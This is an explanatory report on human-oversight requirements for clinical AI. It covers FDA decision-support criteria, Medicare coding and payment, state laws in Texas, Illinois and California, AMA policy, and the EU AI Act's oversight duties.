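# Human-in-the-loop requirements for clinical AI, and how defined roles affect payment and compliance

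## The background: clinical software, human review and Medicare payment

A human-in-the-loop requirement is a rule that a person must check or approve what software produces before it takes effect. In medicine, these requirements apply to clinical AI, which is software that helps clinicians diagnose patients, choose treatments or write up care. Some come from the medical device regulator and some from the laws that license doctors and nurses. In the United States, many come from payment rules. A doctor who bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, states which service a qualified person performed. This is harder to state when software does part of the work, and the rules differ on who the person must be and how much they must do.

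### Four kinds of clinical AI

Most of the AI that American regulators have authorised is used to analyse images or signals. A typical product checks head CT scans for signs of a stroke and alerts a doctor if it finds any, so the doctor reads that scan first. Others look for irregular rhythms in heart recordings. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any earlier year, and over 1,400 since 1995, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

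A risk score is an estimate of how likely something is to happen to a patient, calculated by software from facts about that patient. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document for manufacturers and agency staff, gives the example of a program that uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and one blood test to predict the risk of future cardiovascular events, such as a heart attack.

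Generative assistants answer clinical questions in prose. A doctor might ask which antibiotics are safe in pregnancy and get a paragraph that cites guidelines. The American Medical Association (AMA), a professional body for doctors that also owns the country's main billing codes, surveyed 1,692 doctors in early 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Among those who answered the question on use, 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. That category includes more than question-answering assistants, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many doctors use them.

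An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the visit note, which the doctor then edits. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to use one of two commercial scribes or to work as usual for two months. Doctors using the Nabla scribe cut their time on each note from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so the scribe itself saved about 23 seconds a note. Microsoft's DAX did not significantly change the time. Doctors reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant mistakes, most often omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. Scribes don't give medical advice, but the notes they draft are later used to prepare bills.

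### In the loop, on the loop and full autonomy

The ways a person and a program can share a task differ in who takes the first step that affects the patient, who can stop that step, and when. For example, a clinic could set up software that renews repeat prescriptions in several ways.

| Arrangement | Who acts first | Who can stop the action | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A doctor, who approves each renewal that the software has prepared | The same doctor | Before the renewal goes out |
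| Human on the loop | The software, which sends renewals itself | A doctor who monitors it | Just before a renewal goes out, or soon enough afterwards to cancel it |
| Full autonomy | The software | Nobody, in the individual case | Only later, when people look back over the results and can withdraw the software |

In-the-loop and on-the-loop review differ most when the doctor does nothing, because the patient then gets the prescription renewal only under on-the-loop review.

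In *HCRR 114 Managing AI Tools*, a compliance webinar for health care organisations, Rock, Murray and Walker (2026) described human-in-the-loop review as a check by a trained person who knows enough to validate the output. They applied this to billing codes and documentation as well as to care. This is consultants' advice and has no legal force, but by their definition, approval by someone who could not have judged the output does not count as review.

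The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to the wording of billing codes, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes, but its "autonomous" class includes software that is not fully autonomous. At Level I of that class, the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment and a clinician must accept or reject it, which puts a human in the loop. Levels II and III put a human on the loop. At Level II, the clinician gets a reasonable chance to cancel an action before it happens. At Level III, the software starts the action and continues unless a clinician intervenes, and the AMA still expects a clinician to review how it performs, typically over many interventions.

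All of these arrangements except full autonomy depend on a person's attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The FDA distinguishes two errors that can result: commission, when a clinician follows wrong advice, and omission, when a clinician fails to act because the software gave no prompt.

### Who regulates what

No single American authority decides what the human has to do. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device, which depends largely on what the manufacturer intends the software for. The states license clinicians and set the limits of what each profession may do. State licensing also matters to FDA regulation, because the FDA considers whether software supports a health care professional, which it defines as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state, territory or other governing body. This broad definition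 includes pharmacists, practical nurses and technologists as well as doctors.

Medicare sets conditions of payment through the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it. It does not license anyone or clear devices, and FDA authorisation does not guarantee that Medicare will pay. The law firm Akin Gump notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* (2025) that Medicare has no standard method of covering and paying for every AI device the FDA has authorised. CMS decides item by item or service by service, and the maker of a new tool may not know for some time whether Medicare will consider it "reasonable and necessary".

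Two other bodies enforce the payment rules. The Justice Department brings cases, including under the federal False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false claims for government money. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) investigates fraud and can exclude a provider from federal health programmes.

### One claim, from visit to payment

A 70-year-old woman visits her doctor about a cough. The doctor examines her, takes a chest X-ray on the practice's own machine and interprets the image. The doctor then writes a note, or edits and signs one that an AI scribe drafted. The note records what the doctor found, did and concluded, and an auditor will check it if anyone later questions the bill.

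Someone in the practice then translates the note into codes. The cough or its cause gets an ICD-10 diagnosis code. The visit and the X-ray get service codes from the Healthcare Common Procedure Coding System (HCPCS), which has two levels. Level I is Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the AMA's codes for medical procedures and professional services. Level II covers what CPT leaves out, such as ambulance journeys and equipment for use at home. According to CMS's *Healthcare Common Procedure Coding System (HCPCS)*, the agency decides which Level II codes to add, revise or delete, so Medicare can create a code where the AMA has none.

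New technology often starts with a temporary code, known as a Category III code. The AMA explains in *How CPT® codes pave the path for AI in clinical practice* that these codes let it collect data on how clinicians use a new service and how patients fare, before the service has the evidence required for a Category I code. A tool can therefore have a code and appear on claims well before its value is clear.

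The practice submits its codes on a claim, using either the paper CMS-1500 form or the electronic 837P. CMS's *Medicare Billing* states that both need CPT and HCPCS codes. A private contractor processes the claim for Medicare. American health insurers handle more than 5 billion claims a year, according to HHS's *CMS HCPCS*. At that volume, they mostly pay from the codes, usually trusting that these describe what somebody did, and read the clinical note only in an audit.

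Medicare pays for clinicians' services under the Physician Fee Schedule, which sets each price by multiplying the service's relative value by a fixed dollar amount. The schedule covers physicians, nurse practitioners, physician assistants, physical therapists, psychologists and others. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, reports in *Physician and other health professional services* (2026) that Medicare and its patients paid $93.8 billion under the schedule in 2024 for about 9,000 types of service from just under 1.5 million clinicians.

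*Coding and ancillary policies*, a federal regulation in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), separates a test's technical component, performing the test, from its professional component, interpreting it. In the example, the woman's doctor did both for her chest X-ray and bills the full fee.

Suppose instead that she has the X-ray in a hospital outpatient department and a radiologist there interprets it. The radiologist bills the X-ray code with modifier 26, a suffix that means "interpretation only". Noridian, a Medicare contractor, confirms in *Modifier 26* that the two component fees add up to the full fee. CMS's *0116-Modifiers TC and PC* (2025) authorises auditors to look for claims on which Medicare paid more than the rate for the component billed, and to treat the difference as an overpayment.

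The hospital sends its own claim for taking the image, which Medicare pays under a different scheme, the Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS). According to MedPAC's *Outpatient Hospital Services Payment System* (2025), CMS groups HCPCS codes with similar clinical content and cost into ambulatory payment classifications (APCs) and pays one rate for every service in a group. The rate covers the hospital's nurses, supplies, equipment and rooms, along with other items that CMS regards as integral to the main service. A hospital that buys software to use with its X-rays therefore gets no extra payment for it unless CMS decides to pay for the software separately. CMS can place services too new to have reliable cost data in "new technology" groups, usually for two to three years, and pay the midpoint of a range of costs.

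### Why the person's part matters

A clinician's role in using software can change how the software is regulated. The FDA does not intend to actively regulate the heart-risk program described earlier, so long as it meets the agency's other conditions and leaves its prediction for a clinician to consider. If the same program predicts an event in the next 24 hours, FDA guidance treats it as a device under the agency's oversight. The FDA reasons that in urgent cases a clinician is unlikely to have time to independently review the basis of a recommendation. Software that gives its recommendations to patients or their carers, with no professional in between, also meets the definition of a device.

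Payment also depends on what the person does. If software marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray and the radiologist then interprets the image, the radiologist can bill for the professional work. If the radiologist signs the software's reading without looking at the image, the claim describes an interpretation that no person made. If the software reads the image without a radiologist, there is no professional work to bill, and the hospital or practice gets paid for the reading only if Medicare has a code and a price for the software's work.

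CMS has not settled how to value that work. In July 2026, in its proposed fee schedule for 2027, it asked the public about the payment implications of including technology in primary care. The law firm Epstein Becker Green wrote that Medicare could either treat the technology as another input to a doctor's existing service or recognise the additional clinical work that comes with using it. The firm also worried that a payment system that rewards automation could encourage employers to use fewer clinicians, even if policymakers keep calling for a "human in the loop".

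These rules reflect three competing views of the human role. The first is that a licensed clinician must make every clinical decision, whatever the software recommends. The second is that the amount and kind of human work should depend on what the software produces, such as a measurement or a diagnosis. The third is that some software can safely act without a clinician reviewing each case, provided that people keep checking its overall performance.

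## The view that a licensed clinician must make every decision

States license trained people to practise medicine, and those people then have duties towards patients and answer to a board that can revoke their licence. Software has no licence and no such duties. Doctors' organisations make the fullest version of this argument for requiring a clinician to make every decision, and several legislatures have written parts of it into law.

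### What the doctors' organisations argue

The AMA's policy on clinical AI, reprinted in its *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), calls for a "qualified human" to step in at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences. It defines that person as a licensed physician trained to provide the same service without the software. For example, a radiologist who can read a head scan unaided can overrule stroke software, whereas a family doctor who can't read one could only accept its result. The policy also calls for the physician to step in earlier as the possible harm to the patient grows, and for a human in the loop of medical decisions "with few exceptions".

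The AMA's recent statements give more prominence to the duty to the patient. In June 2026 its House of Delegates, which sets its policy, adopted the principle that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. In *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, said that patients deserve care guided by a physician "who understands their individual needs". Dr Bernard, a committee chair at the Texas Medical Association, went further in that association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. He wants a physician "actively engaged in any kind of clinical decision making".

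The accountability argument fits less well with what doctors ask for themselves. In November 2026 the AMA resolved to seek laws protecting physicians who reject an AI tool's recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. It also wants the vendor, manufacturer or distributor to be liable when a defective product harms a patient, and its older policy is that developers of autonomous systems should be liable for misdiagnoses. The AMA therefore accepts that a company can be responsible for some clinical errors. Licensing does add a named person whom a board can stop from practising, but a regulator can also take a product off the market. Training and the duty to the patient seem to be stronger reasons for requiring a clinician.

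Some doctors worry that software will get its own licence. The AMA's private practice section, which sponsored the 2026 resolution that reprints the policy, cited a Utah pilot in which software renews prescriptions, a bill in Congress on letting FDA-approved AI prescribe drugs, and a think tank's model law for an autonomous AI provider. The section asked the AMA to draft legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing or managing care. It also wanted a law to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state licensing boards, from opening the way to independent licences for AI. The AMA answers the licensing question in the full title of its *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, which ends "Not AI". Its *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor* distinguishes tools that support health care from the practice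 of medicine.

The AMA's "qualified human" is always a physician, which leaves out nurse practitioners and other licensed professionals who treat patients. The AMA is not a neutral judge of who may practise, and the laws below mostly include a wider range of professionals. The AMA has also begun to describe the software's role differently. Its October 2026 framework for agentic AI, meaning software that performs clinical functions itself, starts from the principle that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence", as quoted in Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*. Under the framework, authority and oversight can change as evidence and performance change. If software can earn authority through evidence, its lack of a licence isn't a permanent bar, and this view differs from the other two only in degree.

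### Texas, Illinois and California

None of the AMA's policies binds anyone, but state statutes do. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, is mainly about electronic health records, but one section sets conditions on AI. The duty falls on any "health care practitioner", which covers everyone with a licence, certificate or other authority to provide care in Texas. A practitioner may use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on treatment, if he or she:

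- stays within the scope of the licence;
- uses the AI in a way that no other law restricts or prohibits;
- reviews all records created with AI, in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records.

The practitioner must also tell patients about the AI. The section does not exempt routine records, but its conditions apply to diagnostic use, so they may not cover a doctor who uses an AI scribe only to draft notes.

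The Texas attorney general can ask a court for up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for each knowing one. The maximum is $250,000 if the violator knowingly used protected health information for financial gain. Regulators can suspend or revoke a licence under this law only after three violations.

The only act the Texas section requires of practitioners is a review of records. It also keeps them within their licences whatever AI they use, which implies that the medical decision remains theirs. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) reads the section as requiring the provider to review any AI-generated record or recommendation and to "make the ultimate medical decision". Including recommendations goes slightly beyond the text, since a recommendation that a doctor sees on a screen may never become a record, and the duty to make the decision is an inference from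 the licence rule.

Illinois went further for mental health care with the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025. The act bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work and for supplementary tasks such as keeping client records, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, detect emotions or mental states, or, without the professional's "review and approval", generate treatment plans or recommendations. The professional needs the client's written, informed consent before using AI to support a recorded or transcribed session.

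The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. Its head said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs", according to Digital Health Insights. That closely matches the argument for requiring a licensed clinician, yet the Act's definition of "licensed professional" excludes physicians, so on its face the four limits on AI don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, the same exclusion would also stop psychiatrists from offering therapy at all, which the legislature can hardly have intended.

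California's AB 3030 gives health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices an incentive to have a human provider review what generative AI tells patients. According to the copy of the law archived by AGORA, any written or spoken AI-generated message to a patient about clinical matters must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. The disclaimer comes at the start and end of a phone call and stays on screen throughout a video. Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75* reproduces an exception that waives both requirements if a licensed or certified human provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators added this exception in an amendment, which the Medical Board of California (2024) described to its members that August.

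Under California law, a clinic may send a patient an AI-written message on a clinical matter without review if it labels the message as AI-generated. If a nurse reads the message first, the clinic does not have to tell the patient that software wrote it. This exemption rests on the assumption that a professional's review protects the patient at least as well as a label would, which depends on how carefully the professional reads. The law does not cover messages about appointments and billing. The state's two medical boards have jurisdiction over physicians who break the rule, and licensed clinics and facilities face enforcement under the Health and Safety Code (Morgan Lewis, *California Law Requiring Disclaimers by Healthcare Providers Using GenAI Will Affect Providers*, 2024).

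### The laws of 2026 and federal pre-emption

States passed many more AI laws in 2026. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition counted 115 AI measures passed by legislatures in 30 states, of which governors had signed 108 by mid-October, according to *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organisation. At least five states restricted AI in mental health care, generally by requiring a licensed human to provide therapy, much as Illinois had done. Most of these mental health laws are in force, but those in Rhode Island and California take effect in January 2027. California also passed a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgement when they use clinical AI. This moves part of the duty from the clinician to the employer, who controls how many cases a clinician must get through in a shift.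 Eight states limited insurers' reliance on AI to deny coverage.

Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, but the Senate's version left it out. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, targeted what the White House called state-law obstruction of national AI policy. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and Congress hasn't adopted the national framework the Trump administration has urged, which would override state laws the administration considers unduly burdensome. The duties in Texas, Illinois and California still apply. Judging by the number of new laws, the threat of pre-emption seems to have done little to deter legislators.

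KFF thinks broad pre-emption is less likely now that Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, since many of them have opposed overriding state laws without federal rules to replace them. Some also plan AI bills on expert safety evaluations and on when technology companies are liable for harmful outputs. A federal statute could still override state laws, but it would probably include requirements of its own.

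### Europe's duty to oversee

The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI risk, divides the duty of human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended text, covers the supplier. The supplier must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must enable them to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

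A hospital that uses such a system is a "deployer". The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions a licence, but national laws on who may practise medicine also apply.

Article 14 also does not generally require a person to check each output. It requires this only for remote biometric identification, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it (with some exceptions for policing and border control). For medical systems, the Act requires only that oversight be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so a hospital could comply with a human on the loop where the risk is low.

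These duties do not bind hospitals yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, set 2 August 2028 as the date they start to apply to high-risk AI in medical devices. Under the original timetable, the whole Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. Systems already on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. If a supplier intended a system for public authorities, which may include some public hospitals, both supplier and user have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

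The duty may never take effect in this form. The July amendments removed machinery from the list of products directly subject to the high-risk rules but left medical devices on it. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* explains that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would exempt AI medical devices from those rules but let the Commission write specific ones later. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), expected the EU to use this revision of device law to settle the overlap between device law and the high-risk rules.

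CPME, which represents European doctors, objected in *European Doctors call on the EU to maintain medical devices* (2026) that human oversight was among the safeguards at risk. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both laws and asked the Commission for rules tailored to AI devices. The committee's members also want health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

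### One message under five rules

These rules use different verbs for the human's part, and an example shows how they differ. A woman in treatment for anxiety writes to her clinic that she is sleeping badly. Software drafts a reply telling her to keep a fixed bedtime, give up afternoon coffee and book an earlier appointment.

| Verb | Rule | What the draft needs | If nobody reads it before it goes out |
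|---|---|---|---|
| Read and review | California AB 3030 | A licensed or certified provider, such as a nurse, reads it | The clinic may send it with a disclaimer and contact details |
| Review | Texas SB 1188 | If this counts as diagnostic use, the practitioner reviews it to the Texas Medical Board's standards and discloses the AI | Unclear: the statute sets no deadline, so a later review might do |
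| Review and approve | Illinois therapy law | The therapist approves the advice and gives it to the client personally | The therapist breaks the law |
| Oversee | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | If the software is a high-risk device, the hospital assigns a competent person who can override or stop it | Lawful, if the oversight fits the risk |
| Decide | AMA policy, not law | A physician who could treat the woman unaided settles what she should do | Contrary to the policy |

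Approval requires more than review, because the approver must accept the text. A California nurse who read the draft, noticed a mistake and sent it anyway would still meet the literal terms of the exception, though she might face discipline for the mistake. Deciding requires still more, because the physician has to form a view of the woman's insomnia and might conclude that her medicine is the cause, not coffee. A reviewer who only checks whether the draft is sensible would probably pass it.

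The Illinois row is less certain than it looks. The Act allows AI-generated recommendations that a professional has reviewed and approved, but it also limits AI to administrative and supplementary support, neither of which includes therapeutic communication. A cautious therapist might conclude that software shouldn't draft this reply.

### What counts as review

Critics object that almost none of these laws defines "review", the word they depend on. The Illinois Act defines a client's consent in enough detail to exclude hovering over or muting digital content, but it doesn't define "review and approval". Under AB 3030, a nurse who skims forty drafts in ten minutes has arguably read and reviewed them all. If clinicians miss the software's errors when skimming, the review does little to protect patients and may still reassure everyone involved.

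An earlier version of Texas's SB 1188 set a more specific duty, requiring practitioners to review AI-created records "to ensure that the data is accurate and properly managed", according to a Texas Legislature bill analysis. A House amendment published by the Texas Legislature replaced those words with the reference to the Medical Board's record standards. The change removed accuracy as a stated purpose and left the Board, which regulates doctors, to define the duty. The final Act also requires the Board and several state agencies to adopt rules as necessary. The Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* points out that physicians must also disclose their use of AI but that the law doesn't specify how.

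There are reasonable arguments for leaving the word undefined. Boards and courts already judge doctors by whether they took reasonable care, without a statutory list of steps, and a review that is adequate for a message about sleep would be reckless for a chemotherapy dose. A specialist regulator can also revise its standards faster than a legislature can amend an Act. The AMA similarly argues that medical specialty societies should set the standards for AI in their own fields. But judging care case by case works best after something has gone wrong, and it gives a hospital little help in deciding how many drafts one nurse can properly review in an hour.

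*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the European duty, describes tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments on how well oversight works. A checklist could confirm that a hospital has named a trained overseer. To find out whether that person notices wrong advice, someone would have to insert some deliberately and count how much the overseer misses, and a small practice may not have the time or money to do that.

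So far, professional bodies have mostly addressed how to prepare the reviewer. In June 2026 the AMA "highly recommended" that clinicians be trained before using AI in the medical record, including on the harms an AI-generated document can cause (*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The FSMB convened a workgroup in early October to develop voluntary recommendations on clinical AI for state medical boards.

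## The FDA test for software that a clinician can check

State review laws govern what clinicians do with AI output. Federal device law puts a related condition on makers of clinical decision support (CDS), software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease. The maker must enable clinicians to check the output. CDS that meets four criteria is "non-device CDS", which the FDA does not regulate as a medical device.

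### The four criteria

Congress set the criteria in the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, which added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. In the U.S. Code they sit beside similar exclusions for billing software, wellness apps and electronic records. The test looks at what each software function is intended to do, and the function must meet all four criteria:

1. Input: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
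2. Information: it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. Recommendation: it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. Independent review: it enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on any of them when deciding about an individual patient.

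The FDA's non-binding guidance explains how it reads these criteria and where it intends to enforce the law. It treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but it treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses them is a device. The relevance of the information must also rest on "well-understood and accepted sources", such as guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. The FDA would regulate the heart-risk program described earlier if the program also used genetic variants with no established link to the prediction.

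To meet the recommendation criterion, software must inform a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. A ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat passes, but an instruction to give one particular treatment does not.

### What independent review requires

The FDA recommends that the maker tell the clinician four things: who should use the software and for which patients, what data it needs, how the maker developed and tested it, and what was missing or unexpected in this patient's data. Makers may use other methods that also allow independent review, and some may need to test whether clinicians can use the information.

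In one FDA example, software reads a woman's medical record, including her latest mammogram report, and lists follow-up options for her doctor. The maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and clearly states its purpose and intended users. The decision isn't urgent, and the doctor has the time and training to assess the studies behind it. The FDA still classes the software as a device, because the doctor can't tell which facts it took from the record, whether the maker tested it on separate data, or which factors mattered most for this woman. If the maker disclosed all that, software that gives the same list of options could be a non-device.

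The legal status of this software therefore depends on what a clinician can do with it, whereas a pacemaker is a device whoever is watching it. The definition includes a human role, a reviewer with enough time, training and information to decide mainly on their own judgement. More people can fill this role than the AMA's "qualified human" role, because it is open to pharmacists and practical nurses. The test requires the maker to make review possible but does not require the clinician to carry it out.

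Congress allowed the health secretary to return an exempt software function to regulation as a device after finding that its use would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences. The secretary must first publish the evidence and take public comments for at least 30 days, and must consider whether professionals have a "reasonable opportunity" to review the basis of the software's output.

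### The 2022 and 2026 guidance

The FDA published its first final guidance on the criteria in September 2022 and replaced it on 6 January 2026 without first asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) call this unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency reissued the new guidance with a small correction on 29 January. The statute did not change. The table compares the current text with the 2022 text, as reproduced in Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022).

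| Subject | September 2022 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Risk scores | Fail the recommendation criterion | The FDA intends to leave some alone, such as a long-term heart-risk score |
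| Time-critical decisions | Fail the recommendation and independent-review criteria | Fail the independent-review criterion |
| Automation bias | Counts against software that gives one answer or supports urgent decisions | Counts in judging whether a clinician can review independently, above all in urgent cases |
| Labelling | Plain-language account of inputs, logic or methods, datasets and validation | Summary of the general approach in as much detail as suits the user, still with the data and validation results, but without "information overload" |

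Lawyers disagree about how the change on single recommendations works. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, treats software that gives one recommendation as eligible to be non-device CDS. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that such software still fails the test and that the FDA is only choosing not to regulate it, and the guidance text supports them. The difference matters to a hospital because the FDA can withdraw this leniency, known as enforcement discretion, and the hospital would then be using an unauthorised device. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, adds that the FDA does not explain how a maker should decide that only one option is "clinically appropriate".

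Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* explains that time-critical tools are still not exempt, contrary to what some readers thought. The FDA moved the exclusion for these tools from the recommendation criterion to the independent review criterion, which already included a version of it. The 6 January text left one reference in the old place, which the National Law Review thought might be an oversight, and the 29 January correction removed it.

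In 2022, the FDA warned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer as correct without considering other information. The current guidance also omits this warning, although the FDA now treats single answers more leniently.

### Three products

Suppose a doctor orders the antibiotic metronidazole for a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the software warns that the combination can cause bleeding. The software has compared his medication list with published drug information, so it meets the input and information criteria. The FDA lists interaction warnings among its examples of acceptable recommendations. For independent review, it wants such alerts to link directly to a trusted, current source, such as DailyMed, an online collection of drug labels. The doctor can read the label and choose another antibiotic or monitor the man's clotting more closely. The alert is non-device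 CDS, but the software would be a device if it sent the same warning to the patient.

In the FDA's examples, software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug, is not a device. But software that estimates whether a patient has digoxin poisoning and indicates treatment with the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific directive about an urgent decision.

A chest X-ray triage tool looks for signs of a collapsed lung and moves suspicious images to the top of the radiologist's list. It analyses a medical image, so it fails the input criterion and is a device, even if a radiologist reads every X-ray afterwards. The FDA reaches the same conclusion about software that only ranks possible diagnoses from an image. It does not intend to regulate software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a draft summary with a diagnostic recommendation, which a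 professional should then review, revise and finalise. If that software also analyses the image, the FDA will regulate it.

The radiologist has much the same role in both cases. A radiologist can check a triage tool's flag by looking at the X-ray, which is probably easier than checking a risk score. The test therefore depends on more than how well a person can check the software. Congress kept device regulation for software that analyzes images or signals, whatever the person's role.

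The generative assistant is harder to classify. A doctor types in that a 72-year-old woman has stiff, painful shoulders and blood results showing inflammation. The assistant suggests polymyalgia rheumatica, an inflammatory condition common at her age, and cites a guideline and two studies. The assistant meets the first two criteria because typed notes and laboratory results are medical information. It would fail the first if its maker also intended it to interpret photographs or heart tracings.

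A single diagnosis fails the recommendation criterion. The FDA is lenient toward software that suggests one diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values when the alternatives are "highly improbable". That leniency does not apply here, because rheumatoid arthritis can start in the same way in older people. The assistant should have listed both diagnoses, and a ranked list would have met the criterion. A general-purpose assistant may give one diagnosis in answer to one question and five in answer to the next, so it is hard to classify by its output.

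Citations alone don't satisfy the independent-review criterion either. The FDA describes software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, and classes it as a device because it neither provides the full studies nor shows which of them best match the patient. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), a paper on liability for misdiagnosis, argues that generative models fail this criterion for a more basic reason. A model's explanation of its answer is itself generated and may not reflect how the model reached the answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and a doctor can find out only by opening them. An assistant that supplied full sources and matched them to the patient would have a stronger case for meeting the criterion, but the FDA has not ruled on one. If the maker intended it for chest pain in an emergency department, it would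 still be a device.

### Objections to the test

A clinician may be able to review the basis of a recommendation but never do so. Non-device CDS does not become a device because a doctor accepts every suggestion without checking it. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes a similar criticism of European device law, which uses the maker's intended purpose to separate software that informs a decision from software that drives it, although the software's practical influence depends on how people behave.

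One reply is that the FDA regulates products, while licensing boards, courts and payers judge how doctors use them. That division is sensible, but most state laws that require review don't define what counts as review. The FDA can therefore assume that the clinician checks, while a state assumes that a clinician's check is enough. Experiments on automation bias can measure how often clinicians catch errors in practice.

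A different problem with opaque models is that they may have no basis anyone can review. The FDA seems to use "basis" to mean more than the computation inside the model. If it meant only that computation, no large neural network could pass. The FDA names "AI/ML techniques" beside expert panels and statistical modelling as approaches that a maker might summarise for users, so AI does not fail automatically. On this reading, a doctor can check a proposed diagnosis against a cited guideline without knowing how the model found it. The problem is more serious for software that finds patterns in patient records that no guideline describes. Validation results show how often that software is right, but not whether it is right about a particular patient. The 2026 wording makes it easier to leave this problem unresolved. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or proprietary algorithms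 to welcome the wording, but they also worry about risk scores that nobody has properly validated.

The FDA has not defined "time-critical" either. It regulates software that makes the 24-hour heart-risk prediction mentioned earlier, and intends to leave alone software that estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant, but it does not say where the line falls between them. It also counts software that predicts hospital admission for heart failure as time-critical, without giving a time frame. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA's only cited support for its concern about automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper. Excluding time-critical software is reasonable, because a doctor with no time to check the software can't be the safeguard. A fixed number of hours would make the exclusion clearer but would suit some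 conditions badly. Without one, makers of tools for the cases in between have to guess or ask the FDA.

Covington also criticises the FDA for presenting the 2026 guidance as a document about AI and then saying nothing about AI in it. The criticism is nearly right, since the only mention is the phrase "AI/ML techniques". An industry group replies in Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) that the same test applies whether a rules engine or a generative model produced the output. This describes the statute fairly but doesn't help a maker work out how a chatbot could pass.

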